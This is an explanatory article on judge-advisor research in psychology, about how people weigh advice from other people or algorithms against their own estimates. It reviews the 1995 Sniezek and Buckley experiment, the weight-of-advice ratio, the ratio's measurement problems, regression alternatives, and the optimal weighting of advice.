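# Judge-advisor systems: how people weigh advice from humans and algorithms

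## The judge, the advisor and the 1995 study

In a judge-advisor system, one person, the judge, receives a recommendation from an advisor and then decides alone. The advisor can be a person, a group or an algorithm. A patient who hears a surgeon's opinion is a judge in this sense, and so is a manager who reads a consultant's report. Psychologists and management researchers set up such systems in the laboratory to study how, and how well, people weigh advice against their own opinions.

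Suppose a woman wants to buy a house and thinks it will sell for about £200,000. A friend who knows the street estimates £300,000. She can keep her own estimate (decline), take her friend's (adopt), or choose a figure between the two (compromise). The friend may know far more about houses than she does, which gives the friend influence but not authority, since the buyer signs the offer and lives with the result.

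Her case doesn't quite fit either of the two older fields of decision research. Researchers on individual judgment studied people alone with a problem. Tzioti (2010) points out in *Let Me Give You a Piece of Advice*, a doctoral thesis on advice in marketing, that researchers on small groups studied members who talk freely and share responsibility for the outcome. If the two friends were buying the house together, they would settle the price by talking, and either could refuse the other's figure. Here, the friend can't refuse the buyer's figure.

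Tzioti also separates advice from persuasion. A shop assistant who praises a dress wants a sale, whereas a friend gives an opinion because the shopper asked for one, so the shopper has good reason to treat the same remark differently. The two can overlap in practice, since a paid adviser may also have something to sell. Even so, the distinction identifies the subject of advice research, a decision maker who wants another view and remains free to ignore it.

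Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced the judge-advisor system in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* to fill the gap between research on individual decisions and research on group decisions. On their opening page, as quoted by Chang (2014) in *Is It Best to Have It All*, they called for studies that "represent the social aspect of many important decision making situations". Treffenstädt (2017) explains the reasoning in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*. Studies of individuals involved no interaction, so they could not show how one person takes in another's opinion. Studies of groups involved interaction among equals with interchangeable roles, which is a poor guide to how someone decides when they must listen to others and then answer for the result alone.

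Nine years earlier, in *Use of experts in complex decision making*, Brehmer and Hagafors (1986) had proposed a way to study "staff work", in which a decision maker relies on experts. Tzioti counts theirs as the first paper in the field. The "cueing" in Sniezek and Buckley's title comes from research on overconfidence, some of it by Sniezek herself. Researchers had found that pointing people toward one answer made them less accurate and more confident, because they gave less thought to the alternative. Sniezek and Buckley wanted to know what happens when the cue is another person's advice.

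### The 1995 experiment

The judges in the experiment chose answers to knowledge questions, and each had more than one advisor. The advisors were real participants who wrote down their recommendations. The experimenters passed these to the judges, and the two sides did not converse. The advisors gave their confidence in each recommendation as a probability. A confidence of 0.5 meant that the advisor was guessing, as it would on a question with two possible answers. *The communication and influence of confidence and uncertainty* (Wesson, 2005), a doctoral thesis on how confidence persuades, describes the design and results in detail.

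Sniezek and Buckley varied what judges saw and when. Judges in the independent condition read the question and made a tentative choice before seeing any advice, and they could then keep or change that choice. Judges in the cued condition received the advice with the question, so they could either think the question through or copy the advice. Judges in the dependent condition never saw the question and had only the advisors' answers and their confidence in them.

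The two researchers expected judges to follow the advisors when the advisors agreed, and to side with the most confident one when they disagreed. Both predictions held. When the advisors agreed, judges chose the shared answer between 86.5 and 94.9 percent of the time, depending on the condition. They did so even when the advisors rated their own confidence at 0.5, indicating that they were guessing.

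Disagreement brought the advisors' confidence into play:

| Condition | What the judge had | How often the judge chose the most confident advisor's answer when advisors disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | The question, a tentative choice, then the advice | 63.1% |
| Cued | The question and the advice together | 70.6% |
| Dependent | The advice without the question | 90.2% |

Without advice, judges picked those same answers 49 percent of the time, about what chance would produce. All three figures in the table are well above this baseline, though Sniezek and Buckley conceded that it is not technically a control group. Judges who answered first and judges who saw the advice with the question differed by 7.5 percentage points, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that forming one's own answer first offers some protection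 against a confident advisor. The most striking figure, 90.2 percent, is probably the least informative, because judges who have not seen the question have little besides the advice to go on, and few decisions outside a laboratory are made that way.

Judges were right 66.6 percent of the time when they based their decisions on agreement among advisors, and 58.4 percent of the time when they relied on an advisor's confidence. The most confident advisor had only a modest chance of being more correct than the others.

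A hypothetical example shows why agreement is a better sign than confidence that an answer is right. Suppose two advisors each answer 60 percent of two-option questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. Both will be right on 36 percent of the questions and both wrong on 16 percent, so when they agree, they are right 36 times out of 52, or 69 percent of the time. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the judge needs another way to tell which. Confidence helps only if the more confident advisor is usually the more accurate one, and in this task confidence was only weakly related to accuracy.

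Sniezek and Buckley had also expected disagreement to make judges think harder about the alternatives, but it did not. They suggest that people take a dispute among advisors as a sign that the question is difficult, and then assume that whoever sounds surest probably knows the answer. Wesson calls this shortcut the confidence heuristic.

The judges' confidence did not depend on the condition, which is perhaps the more troubling result. Judges who had never seen the questions were about as sure of their choices as those who had read each question, tried to answer it and then consulted the advisors.

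Ten years later Wesson repeated the comparison between answering first and seeing the advice at once, this time with one advisor per question. She gave 86 psychology undergraduates 60 general knowledge questions with two options each. On each question, one of three fictitious friends recommended an answer. One friend always used highly confident words, another moderately confident words and the third doubtful words. Each friend was right exactly half the time.

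Students who had first answered alone chose the recommended answer 71.9 percent of the time, compared with 64.3 percent for students who saw the advice with the question. This reverses the order found in 1995. The questions were so hard that people in a pilot study scored at chance, and Wesson suggests that uncertainty makes people more open to someone else's confidence. Students who had just guessed at 60 questions would have been very uncertain.

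The effect of answering first fell just short of significance in one experiment and reversed in the other, so it remains unsettled for choices. Later researchers studied it again with numerical estimates. In both experiments, people were more likely to follow confident advice. Wesson's students followed the most confident friend 82.7 percent of the time if they had answered first and 75.2 percent if they had not. For the doubtful friend, the figures were 60.0 and 52.6 percent. Accuracy stayed at about 51 percent with or without advice, because no friend did better than chance. Yet following the confident friend raised the students' confidence in their answers from about 39 to about 55 on a 100-point scale.

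### From choices to a weighted blend

In their 1995 study, Sniezek and Buckley measured choices and confidence, not how judges combined their own numerical estimates with advice. The usual description of a judge-advisor experiment is credited to them even though it includes numerical estimates.

The difference matters because a judge choosing between two answers cannot compromise. When the advisor disagrees, the judge can only stay or switch, so a researcher can only measure how often the final choice matches the advice. Treffenstädt notes that the precision of this measure depends heavily on the number of questions. With ten questions, the match rate can change only in steps of ten percentage points. It also includes answers that the judge would have given anyway, which is why the 1995 figures mean little without the 49 percent baseline.

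Questions with numerical answers avoid much of this. Chang gives the sales value of a product and the probability of an event as typical examples. A judge can move any part of the way from one number to another, so a single question yields a graded measure of how much advice the judge took.

Harvey and Fischer (1997) and Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger (2000) introduced the blend to the field. In *Taking advice*, Harvey and Fischer gave people low, medium or high training on a task in which some judgments mattered more than others. In a later test session, they replaced feedback with advice. Treffenstädt credits them with the ratio that measures how far a judge moves toward the advice.

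Harvey and Fischer measured how much advice judges took, which revealed patterns that a simple tally of matches would have made much harder to see. All judges took more advice from advisors with more experience than themselves, and the amount rose with the difference in experience. Experienced judges took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments as on others, which Harvey and Fischer read as an attempt to share responsibility when an error would be serious. Even experienced judges took some advice from novices. *Taking advice* therefore proposes a model with three components: people are reluctant to reject help outright, they try to improve their judgment, and they share responsibility.

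The standard trial since then begins with a question that has a numerical answer, such as what a certain house will sell for. The judge writes down an initial estimate alone, and the experimenter then shows the judge the advisor's estimate. The judge then gives a final estimate, which may be the same as the first and counts as the answer of the whole system. A session usually contains several such questions. Researchers need the initial estimate to tell how far the judge moved toward the advice, because a final estimate of 230,000 pounds could be a large concession to the advisor or none at all.

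In many of these experiments, no advisor is present. The advice may be computer-generated numbers, or answers that participants in an earlier experiment gave without knowing anyone would use them. This lets researchers isolate the effect of the advice and choose how good the advice is.

Sniezek and two colleagues complained in 2004 that, with this method, advisors who are not part of the experiment cannot react to the judge or try to influence what the judge does. Harvey and Fischer, for instance, suggested that people take a token amount of advice partly to keep the advisor willing to help in future. A judge looking at numbers from a computer has less reason to worry about that.

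The standard trial also covers only one kind of advice. Chang reports that Dalal and Bonaccio (2010) distinguished five kinds: a recommendation for an option, a recommendation against one, neutral information about the options, guidance on how to decide, and emotional support. The advisor's estimate in a standard trial is closest to a recommendation for an option, usually without reasons. Dalal and Bonaccio found that decision makers responded most favourably to neutral information, and an estimate alone provides little of that.

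Within those limits the trial yields three numbers, and a short equation connects them:

final = (1 − w) × initial + w × advice

Here w is the weight of advice, which is how far the judge moves toward the advice as a share of the distance between it and the initial estimate. The judge's own estimate gets the remaining weight, 1 − w. Suppose the house buyer, who began at 200 (in thousands of pounds) and heard 300 from her friend, finishes at 230. She moved 30 of the 100 between her estimate and the advice, so w = 0.30. The equation then gives 0.70 × 200 + 0.30 × 300 = 140 + 90 = 230.

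Multiplying out the right-hand side and collecting the terms in w turns the equation into final = initial + w × (advice − initial). From there it is one step to the ratio that researchers calculate:

w = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

The ratio w would be 0 if she had declined the advice and stayed at 200, and 1 if she had adopted it and moved to 300. A final estimate of 250, the average of the two opinions, gives w = 0.50. The ratio usually falls between 0 and 1. Its most obvious fault is that it is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate.

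Judges do not report w and may not know it, so researchers infer it from the numbers. In *Receiving other people's advice* (2004), for example, Yaniv worked out people's weighting policies from their initial opinions, the advice and their final judgments. The weight therefore measures how far a judge moved toward the advice, but not why. A buyer who goes from 200 to 230 because she respects her friend's knowledge of the street has a w of 0.30, and so does a buyer who makes the same move to spare her friend's feelings.

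## How the weight of advice is measured

The ratio w = (final − initial) / (advice − initial) works well for the house buyer, who settled between her own figure and her friend's. But some judges start with almost the same estimate as the advisor, and others move away from the advice or go past it. How researchers handle these trials can change the average weight they report.

### Where the ratio breaks

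Suppose the buyer values six houses, and her initial estimate is 200 (in thousands of pounds) each time. The gap is the advice minus her initial estimate, and the move is her final estimate minus her initial one.

| House | Advice | Final estimate | Gap | Move | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 230 | 100 | 30 | 0.30 |
| B | 260 | 200 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 202 | 210 | 2 | 10 | 5.00 |
| D | 300 | 180 | 100 | −20 | −0.20 |
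| E | 240 | 260 | 40 | 60 | 1.50 |
| F | 200 | 205 | 0 | 5 | undefined |

The ratio causes no problems for houses A and B. For house C, she moves her estimate a third as far as she did for A, yet the ratio is almost seventeen times as large because her friend's estimate was only 2 away from hers. She probably just reconsidered the house herself, and dividing that small change by an even smaller gap produced a weight of 500 percent.

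For house D she moves away from the advice, perhaps because she thinks her friend always overprices. For house E she overshoots the advice, which can be sensible if her friend's higher figure persuades her that both of them have been underestimating prices on the street. She isn't settling between the two numbers in either case, so the ratio no longer describes what she did.

For house F the gap is zero, so there is no ratio to calculate. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a comparison of how patients with schizophrenia and control participants take advice, explains that when the advice equals the initial estimate, a judge who keeps that estimate could be ignoring the advice or following it.

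Such trials are uncommon. In that comparison, 2.33 percent of initial answers were identical to the advice. In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, the final estimate fell between the initial estimate and the advice in 97 percent of 792 cases. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* cites earlier research in which judges overshot the advice about 6 percent of the time. But a few extreme ratios can noticeably change an average. If 99 trials average 0.30 and one more has a ratio of 5, the mean rises to about 0.35.

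Even a ratio between 0 and 1 depends on the scale used to calculate it. In *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) asked 216 people to estimate quantities that ranged from the marbles in a jar to the stars in the Milky Way. They calculated weights from the logarithms of the estimates, reasoning that people represent numbers roughly logarithmically. Suppose a judge starts at 100, hears 10,000 and finishes at 1,000. On the ordinary scale she has moved 900 out of 9,900, a weight of 0.09. In base-10 logarithms she starts at 2, hears 4 and finishes at 3, so she has moved 1 out of 2, a weight of 0.50. The choice of scale matters less when the numbers are close together. House A's ratio, for example, would rise only from 0.30 to 0.34.

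### Truncation and exclusion

Researchers usually deal with awkward ratios by truncating them, which means replacing them with the nearest permitted value, or by leaving them out. Here is what several such rules do to the buyer's average:

| Rule | Houses used | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every ratio that exists | 5 | 1.32 |
| Set ratios below 0 to 0 and above 1 to 1 | 5 | 0.46 |
| Ignore minus signs, then set ratios above 1 to 1 | 5 | 0.50 |
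| Leave out ratios below 0 or above 1 | 2 | 0.15 |
| Leave out ratios below −1.3 or above 1.3 | 3 | 0.03 |

Most cases in this example are difficult, so averages from real data will differ far less. Still, someone who saw only the results could conclude either that the buyer takes half of her friend's advice or that she takes almost none of it.

*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* defines the weight with absolute values and caps it at 1, because the researchers saw no reason for a judge to give advice more than 100 percent of the weight. The overshoot for house E suggests that a judge sometimes has a reason. Absolute values create a worse problem, since they turn the buyer's move away from her friend's advice on house D into a weight of +0.20. *Vigilant conservatism* also uses absolute values, but the researchers first removed every final estimate outside the interval, so moves away from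 the advice were not counted as moves toward it.

Truncating ratios at both ends can bias their average, depending on where that average lies. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* gives 0.3 as the mean weight that judge-advisor studies typically report. If random error scatters ratios evenly around 0.3, more of them will fall below 0 than above 1. Raising the low ones to 0 then adds more to the average than lowering the high ones to 1 subtracts, so the judges appear more receptive to advice than they were.

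Excluding trials where the advice equals the initial estimate can remove participants' best answers. *Vigilant conservatism* gave participants the correct answer as advice on the ordinary questions, so the advice matched their initial estimate only when they were already right. The researchers had to drop those sixteen trials, 2 percent of the total.

Excluding trials can bias a comparison between groups or tasks if one loses more trials than the other. This is of little concern in *Belief Revision and Delusions*, where 2.38 percent of patients' initial answers and 2.29 percent of controls' equalled the advice. The shares were less even in *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates*, where participants judged how old or how trustworthy a face looked. Exact matches excluded 2.6 percent of the age trials and 1.0 percent of the trustworthiness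 trials. The researchers then removed weights beyond 1.3 in either direction, which excluded another 0.6 and 1.4 percent, respectively. These exclusions are too small to erase a large difference in weight between the two tasks, but they might erase a difference of one or two hundredths.

### Fitting a line to the moves

Averaging ratios gives every trial an equal say, however small its gap. Regression avoids this by using all the trials together. A researcher plots each move against its gap and fits a straight line, and the slope of the line is the weight. If the line has to pass through the origin, so that a gap of zero predicts no move, the slope is

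slope = sum of (gap × move) / sum of (gap × gap)

Suppose a judge moves 10 units toward the advice when the gap between the advice and the judge's initial estimate is 10, and 20 units when the gap is 100. The ratios of movement to gap are 1.0 and 0.2, and their mean is 0.60. The slope of a regression of movement on gap through the origin is (10 × 10 + 100 × 20) / (10 × 10 + 100 × 100) = 2,100 / 10,100, or about 0.21.

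Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The mean ratio is the share of the gap that this judge crosses on an average trial. The slope is the single weight that predicts the size of her moves with the smallest squared errors. Squaring gives the trial with the gap of 100 about 99 percent of the influence on the slope. A researcher who cares about large disagreements might want that, but a few distant pieces of advice can then determine the result. If the judge had used the same weight on both trials, the two numbers would agree, so the difference between 0.60 and 0.21 is a sign that one weight doesn't describe her.

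For example, *Quantifying the effects of social influence* (Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer, 2013) reanalysed an experiment in which groups of 12 people answered six factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. Each person answered every question five times. In one condition, people saw the average of the group's guesses after each round. For each question, the researchers used 192 revisions to fit the change in a person's guess to the distance between that person's previous guess and the average.

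A straight line fitted the data for each of the six questions, even though the correct answers differed by about ten orders of magnitude. Fitting each question separately kept the largest numbers from dominating the fit. The line did not have to pass through the origin, and a few outliers shifted its intercept, so the researchers relied on the slope.

Mavrodiev and colleagues also conclude that differences between individuals don't affect how people adjust their guesses, but this doesn't follow from a line fitted to everyone at once. If half the group ignored the average and the other half adopted it, the fitted slope could be about 0.5 even though nobody had moved halfway. An average of ratios can hide the same split.

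### Two proposals for better regressions

In 2023, three commentaries accompanied a large review of advice research. Dalal and Baines, who wrote one of them, think that researchers rely too heavily on the weight of advice and similar formulas, according to Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023), in *The Methodology and Theory of Future Research on Advice-Based Decisions*. They recommend polynomial regression, which other psychologists already use to study how two measurements jointly affect a third. For one advisor, the equation is

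final = b₀ + b₁ × initial + b₂ × advice + b₃ × initial² + b₄ × initial × advice + b₅ × advice²

The blend behind the ratio is a special case of this equation in which b₀, b₃, b₄ and b₅ are zero and b₁ and b₂ add up to 1. Using the ratio means assuming these conditions, whereas the regression can be used to test them. The last three terms also let the influence of the advice vary with the sizes of the initial estimate and the advice. For example, the influence can fade as the advice gets further from the initial estimate.

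Suppose the buyer always averages the two estimates and then adds 20, because she thinks everyone underestimates prices in this town. She starts at 200 again. If her friend suggests 210, she finishes at 225 and the ratio is 2.5. If he suggests 300, she finishes at 270 and the ratio is 0.7. If he suggests 100, she finishes at 170 and the ratio is 0.3. She uses the same rule each time, but the ratios make her seem to overshoot the advice in the first case, favor her friend's estimate in the second, and favor her own in the third. Given enough houses with different starting estimates, the regression would find a weight of 0.5 on each estimate and a constant of 20.

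The regression estimates six coefficients instead of one, so each judge must answer more questions, or the researcher must pool judges who may behave differently. Good judges and good advisors also tend to give high estimates for the same houses, which makes it hard to tell whose estimate influenced the final one. Kämmer and colleagues, who wrote the original review, agree that the method belongs in advice research, but as an addition to the existing tools. They want researchers to use it to check whether a finding holds when the measure changes. This seems the right use for it, because a result that appears with the ratio but not with the regression may depend on the ratio's assumptions.

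A less drastic change comes from Rebholz, Biella and Hütter, in *Reassessing selected wisdom of crowds findings by process-consistent statistical modeling*. They keep the blend but estimate its weight by regression. Their objection to the ratio is that it mixes the judge's own estimates with the advice, which comes from outside, in a single index. In their model, as Rebholz (2023) sets it out, the final estimate is the thing to explain:

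final = w × advice + (1 − w) × initial + error

The weight w combines an overall average, an adjustment for each judge, an adjustment for each question, and the effects of whatever the researcher varied, such as the source of the advice. The name "mixed-effects" refers to this mix of general effects and individual adjustments.

The error term limits the effect of house C. With a weight of 0.30, the equation predicts a final estimate of 200.6. The buyer's final estimate was 210, and the model treats the remaining 9.4 as error. The ratio has no error term, so it counts the whole move as a response to the advice and divides it by 2.

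The equation can also include several advisors, each with a separate weight. A different form of it can handle tasks in which people revise someone else's answer without first giving their own. *Time for an update* (Schreiner et al., 2024) used these regression weights to study how people revise their beliefs in light of scientific evidence. But the model assumes that the weights on the judge and the advice add up to 1, so in the form above it would misdescribe the buyer who always adds 20.

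### Noise and the need for a control group

None of these methods removes a more basic problem. People give different answers when they face the same question twice, because an initial estimate reflects both a settled belief and noise, such as a hasty guess or rounding. On the second attempt a judge may return to the settled belief, and this shift enters the ratio as if the advice had caused it.

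Suppose a judge ignores advice and believes a house is worth 200. His first estimate is 180 one day and 220 another, but each time he thinks again and settles on 200.

| Advice | Initial estimate | Final estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 180 | 200 | 0.17 |
| 300 | 220 | 200 | −0.25 |
| 210 | 180 | 200 | 0.67 |
| 210 | 220 | 200 | 2.00 |

When the advice is 300, the average ratio is −0.04, close to the true value of 0. Truncating the ratios at 0 and 1 raises the average to 0.08, and ignoring minus signs raises it to 0.21. When the advice is 210, the average is 1.33, so a judge who ignored the advice appears to have moved past it. An error in the initial estimate changes both the move and the gap, because the estimate appears in the top and bottom of the ratio.

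Regression through the origin has the same weakness. It gives a weight of 0.04 when the advice is 300 and 0.80 when the advice is 210. Noise can therefore make people seem to give more weight to advice that is close to their own opinion, even if they ignore all of it.

The remedy is a control group of judges who give an initial estimate, receive no advice, and then answer again. The researcher calculates their weights as if they had seen the advice the other judges saw. Any movement toward the advice in this group must come from second thoughts, noise or a drift in everyone's estimates.

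Subtracting the control group's slope from the advised group's slope is a good first step, but it doesn't recover the weight. Suppose judges give advice a weight of 0.30 when they combine it with their settled belief, and their noise is the same as in the example. With advice 10 above that belief, the slope is 0.86 in the advised group and 0.80 in the control group. The difference is only 0.06 because noise alone produces a slope of 0.80, so even a weight of 1 would add only 0.20. Dividing the difference by 1 − 0.80 recovers the weight, since 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30.

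How much this noise matters depends on whether judges reconsider their first answer. A judge who can see or remember that answer may repeat it exactly, and then both answers contain the same noise and it creates no false movement. Jayles and colleagues found a peak at a weight of zero in every condition, made up of people who kept their initial estimate, so at least some judges do this. A control group would show how the rest behave.

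The experiment that Mavrodiev and colleagues reanalysed included people who answered five times without learning anything about the others' guesses. In the plots for two typical questions, how these people changed their guesses had no particular relation to their distance from the group average, but there was a relation among people who saw the average. This supports the view that the information caused the movement. The researchers ruled out a causal link in the uninformed group in advance, since nobody there could respond to an average they had not seen. That is correct, but a relation can still appear without a causal link, because someone whose first guess was unusually high will tend to guess lower next time, which is usually closer to the average.

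Asking people for an initial estimate may alter the behaviour that the study is meant to measure. Himmelstein and Budescu report in *The Effect of Explicit Prior Judgment Elicitation on Belief Change* that past research has found clear differences between the final beliefs of people who first had to state an opinion and those of people who did not. Outside the laboratory, many people hear advice before they settle on a number. A control group that answers twice can't show how they would respond, so a study needs another group that receives the advice without giving an initial estimate.

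### Choices and changes in confidence

A judge who answers yes or no has no distance to move, so researchers need another measure. The switching rate is the share of disagreements after which the judge changes to the advisor's answer:

switching rate = switches to the advisor's answer / initial disagreements

The switching rate, which is the share of initial disagreements where the judge changes to the advisor's answer, is more informative than how often the final choice matches the advice. Suppose one judge agrees with her advisor on 60 of 100 questions from the start and switches on 10 of the other 40. Her final choice matches the advice 70 percent of the time. A second judge agrees on 80 questions from the start and never switches, so his match rate is 80 percent even though the advice changed none of his answers. The switching rates, 25 percent for her and 0 for him, correctly show that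 she was more receptive.

The switching rate also makes some older figures easier to interpret. In Wesson's experiment on confident and doubtful friends, students who had first given their own answer went on to choose the recommended answer 71.9 percent of the time. The questions had two options, and both students and friends were right about half the time, so they would have agreed on about half the questions by chance. If the students kept those answers, they must have switched after about 44 percent of disagreements. The same calculation gives a switching rate of 65 percent for the most confident friend and 20 percent for the doubtful one, a much larger difference than between the original figures of 82.7 and 60.0 percent.

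Noise also affects the switching rate. With two options, a judge who disagrees with the advisor and changes her mind for any reason ends up with the advisor's answer. Someone who guessed at random each time would switch after half of all disagreements, even without reading the advice. A control group that answers twice would show how often people change their minds without advice. Researchers also need an initial choice to calculate a switching rate, so they can't calculate one for two of the three conditions in the 1995 experiment.

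Advice can also have an effect without changing the answer. Suppose the buyer's best guess is £200,000. She thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the price will fall between £180,000 and £220,000, and a 30 percent chance on each side. Her friend, who knows the street, also says £200,000. She keeps her best guess but now puts 70 percent on the middle range and 15 percent on each side. The ratio is undefined, and if her friend had said £201,000 and she had still kept her guess, it would have been zero. Yet she has moved 30 percentage points of probability into the middle range, and she might now bid with much less hesitation.

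In *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, Soll, Palley and Rader (2022) developed a measure called the influence of advice. It compares the probabilities people assign to all possible answers before and after receiving advice, so it reflects changes in confidence as well as in the best guess. In several experiments, they varied the quality of the advisor and measured how closely the advice agreed with a person's initial opinion. When a high-quality advisor largely agreed with them, people barely changed their best guess and their accuracy hardly improved, but their confidence rose significantly.

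By this measure, people take more advice than their best guesses suggest, though they don't always benefit from it. Some extra confidence is reasonable when a good advisor independently reaches the same answer, but Soll and colleagues point out that people are typically overconfident already, and agreement can make them more so. The usual exclusion rules remove trials in which the judge and the advisor agree exactly, so researchers who rely on the ratio discard some of the cases where overconfidence is most likely to grow.

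## How much weight advice deserves

The house buyer gave her friend's estimate a weight of 0.30. Whether that was too little depends on how large each person's errors tend to be and whether the two tend to err in the same direction. We can't judge this from one house, but over many houses, one weight would bring her final estimates closest to the selling prices, and we can find it with a little algebra.

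### The optimal weight

The judge's typical error, sJ, and the advisor's, sA, are each the square root of that person's average squared error. Errors are in thousands of pounds, so a judge with an sJ of 10 typically misses by roughly £10,000. We assume that neither person leans systematically high or low. The error correlation, r, is 0 if the judge's errors are unrelated to the advisor's, and it approaches 1 as the two more consistently miss in the same direction on the same houses.

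A judge who blends two estimates also blends their errors. Her final error is (1 − w) times her own error plus w times the advisor's. Squaring this and averaging over many questions gives

expected squared error = (1 − w)² sJ² + w² sA² + 2w(1 − w) r sJ sA

The term with sJ² is what remains of her own error, and the term with sA² is the error she takes on from the advisor. The last term is zero when the errors are unrelated. It is positive when judge and advisor tend to miss in the same direction, because their errors then add up instead of cancelling. Plotted against w, the whole expression is a U-shaped curve, and its lowest point is at

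w = (sJ² − r sJ sA) / (sJ² + sA² − 2 r sJ sA)

The product r sJ sA measures the error that the judge and advisor share. The numerator is the judge's squared error minus this shared part, which the advice can't correct because it contains the same error. The denominator is the average squared gap between the two estimates. So the optimal weight is the share of that squared gap that comes from the judge's errors rather than the advisor's.

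A researcher who knows the true answers can find this weight with the same regression of moves on gaps, replacing the judge's actual move with the move that would have taken her to the truth.

When the errors are uncorrelated, the formula simplifies to w = sJ² / (sJ² + sA²). Bednarik and Schultze (2015) reach the same result in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* by asking which value is most likely to be true given both estimates. In their example the judge's squared error is three times the advisor's, so the advice deserves a weight of 75 percent.

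Here are three cases, with the error that results from the best weight and from a weight of 0.3:

| Judge's error | Advisor's error | Error correlation | Best weight | Error at best weight | Error at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 7.1 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 7.9 |

Without advice, the judge's error is 10 in every row. When the advisor is as accurate as she is, a judge who gives the advice a weight of 0.3 gets most of the possible benefit. When the advisor's errors are half the size of hers, that weight leaves her with an error of 7.2, compared with 4.5 at the best weight. Squared error rises above its minimum with the square of the distance from the best weight, so the added error is small near that weight and grows quickly farther away.

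In the last row, the judge's own estimate deserves no weight because, with these numbers, her error is on average the advisor's error plus some extra noise of her own. Combining her estimate with his would only add that noise. This happens whenever the error correlation equals the advisor's error divided by the judge's, here 5/10.

Above that point the best weight exceeds 1. At a correlation of 0.7 it is 1.18, because the judge tends to err in the same direction as the advisor, but by more. If he is 5 too low, she is typically 7 too low, so when his estimate is above hers, both are probably too low. She is then right to overshoot his advice, although this only reduces the error from 5.0 to 4.8. A researcher who truncates weights at 1 would hide this overshooting.

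The curve also shows that advice reduces the judge's error only when its weight is between zero and twice the best weight. An equally good advisor therefore helps at any weight short of full adoption, which would leave her error at 10. An independent advisor with an error of 30 deserves a weight of 0.1, and a judge who gives him more than 0.2 would do better alone. Giving his estimate and hers equal weight would raise her error from 10 to 15.8.

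### Averaging and choosing

Judges rarely know sJ, sA or r, so a rule that needs none of them is attractive. Simple averaging is such a rule, and Larrick and Soll (2006) explain in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* why it does so well. Two estimates bracket the truth when one is too low and the other too high, and averaging them then cancels part of the error.

The buyer estimates 200 and her friend estimates 300, so their average is 250. If the house sells for 240, she is 40 too low and he is 60 too high, for a mean miss of 50, but the average estimate misses by only 10. If the house sells for 340, both are too low, by 140 and 40, and the average estimate misses by 90. This equals the mean of their two misses, so averaging neither helps nor hurts.

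The average of two estimates is never further from the truth than the estimates themselves are on average, and it is closer whenever they bracket the truth, meaning that one is too high and the other too low. If their errors are independent and equally likely to be high or low, two estimates bracket the truth half the time. If the errors also follow a bell curve but have a correlation of 0.5, only a third of pairs do.

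Larrick and Soll found that participants often wrongly expected the average of two people's estimates to be no more accurate than the average person. Participants made this mistake when reasoning from summary data, from particular estimates and in the abstract. They made it less often when the experimenters made it easier to see that the two estimates fell on opposite sides of the truth.

Still, averaging can beat the mean error of two estimates and be much less accurate than the better one. When the house sold for 340, the buyer would have done much better to adopt her friend's 300 than to average. Soll and Larrick (2009) compared averaging with choosing, which means either declining the advice or adopting it whole. Their PAR model is named after its three ingredients: the probability that the judge can tell who is more accurate, the difference in accuracy, and the redundancy of the two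 estimates. Averaging was the better strategy in most conditions. Choosing is better when one person is much more accurate and the judge can easily tell who it is. A shared bias also favours choosing, because it puts more pairs of estimates on the same side of the truth.

When two people's errors are independent, averaging their estimates gives a lower squared error on average than always choosing the more accurate person, unless one person's typical error is more than 1.73 times the other's (a threefold difference in squared error). When the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the threshold falls to 1.30 because the estimates are partly redundant.

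To benefit from choosing one source, the judge also has to pick the better one. If the judge's error is 10, the adviser's is 5, and the two are independent, always adopting the advice gives an error of 5.0, while averaging gives 5.6. But if the judge picks the wrong source at random on one question in ten, choosing gives 5.7, slightly worse than averaging. Most people would find it hard to judge a friend's knowledge of house prices that reliably, let alone their own.

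### When the judge misreads the advisor

Soll and Larrick's model covers only averaging and choosing, but judges also settle on unequal blends such as 70/30, which Bednarik and Schultze added in 2015. They assumed independent, unbiased errors and a judge who weights each estimate by how accurate she thinks it is. If m is the advisor's squared error divided by the judge's, the advice deserves a weight of 1 / (1 + m). A judge who thinks the ratio is p times its true value gives the advice a weight of 1 / (1 + pm) instead. For example, a p of 3 means that she overrates herself threefold.

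A judge who reads the ratio correctly always does at least as well by weighting as by averaging or choosing. The useful question is how wrong she can be before a cruder rule wins. Because the loss depends only on the distance from the best weight, an unequal weight beats averaging if it is closer to the best weight than 0.5 is. For a judge with an error of 10, the ranges are:

| Advisor's error | Best weight | Weights that beat averaging | Weights that beat always adopting the advice |
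|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.10 to 1 |
| 6.7 | 0.69 | 0.50 to 0.88 | 0.38 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.50 to 1 | 0.60 to 1 |
| 2.5 | 0.94 | 0.50 to 1 | 0.88 to 1 |

When the judge and advisor are almost equally accurate, only a narrow range of weights improves on averaging, and the gain is small. Almost any weighting that favors the advisor is an improvement if he is clearly more accurate. But when the advisor's error is 2.5, the judge does better to adopt his estimate outright than to blend it cautiously with her own.

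Bednarik and Schultze illustrate how much misjudgment weighting can tolerate with a judge whose error is 50 percent larger than the advisor's. They write that she beats averaging even if she misreads the difference by 50 percent in either direction. This holds if "error" means typical error, as in the row for 6.7, where her misreadings lead to weights of 0.60 and 0.82. It fails if "error" means squared error, the quantity in their formulas. The best weight is then 0.60, and the same misreadings lead to 0.50, which is averaging, and 0.75, which is worse than averaging.

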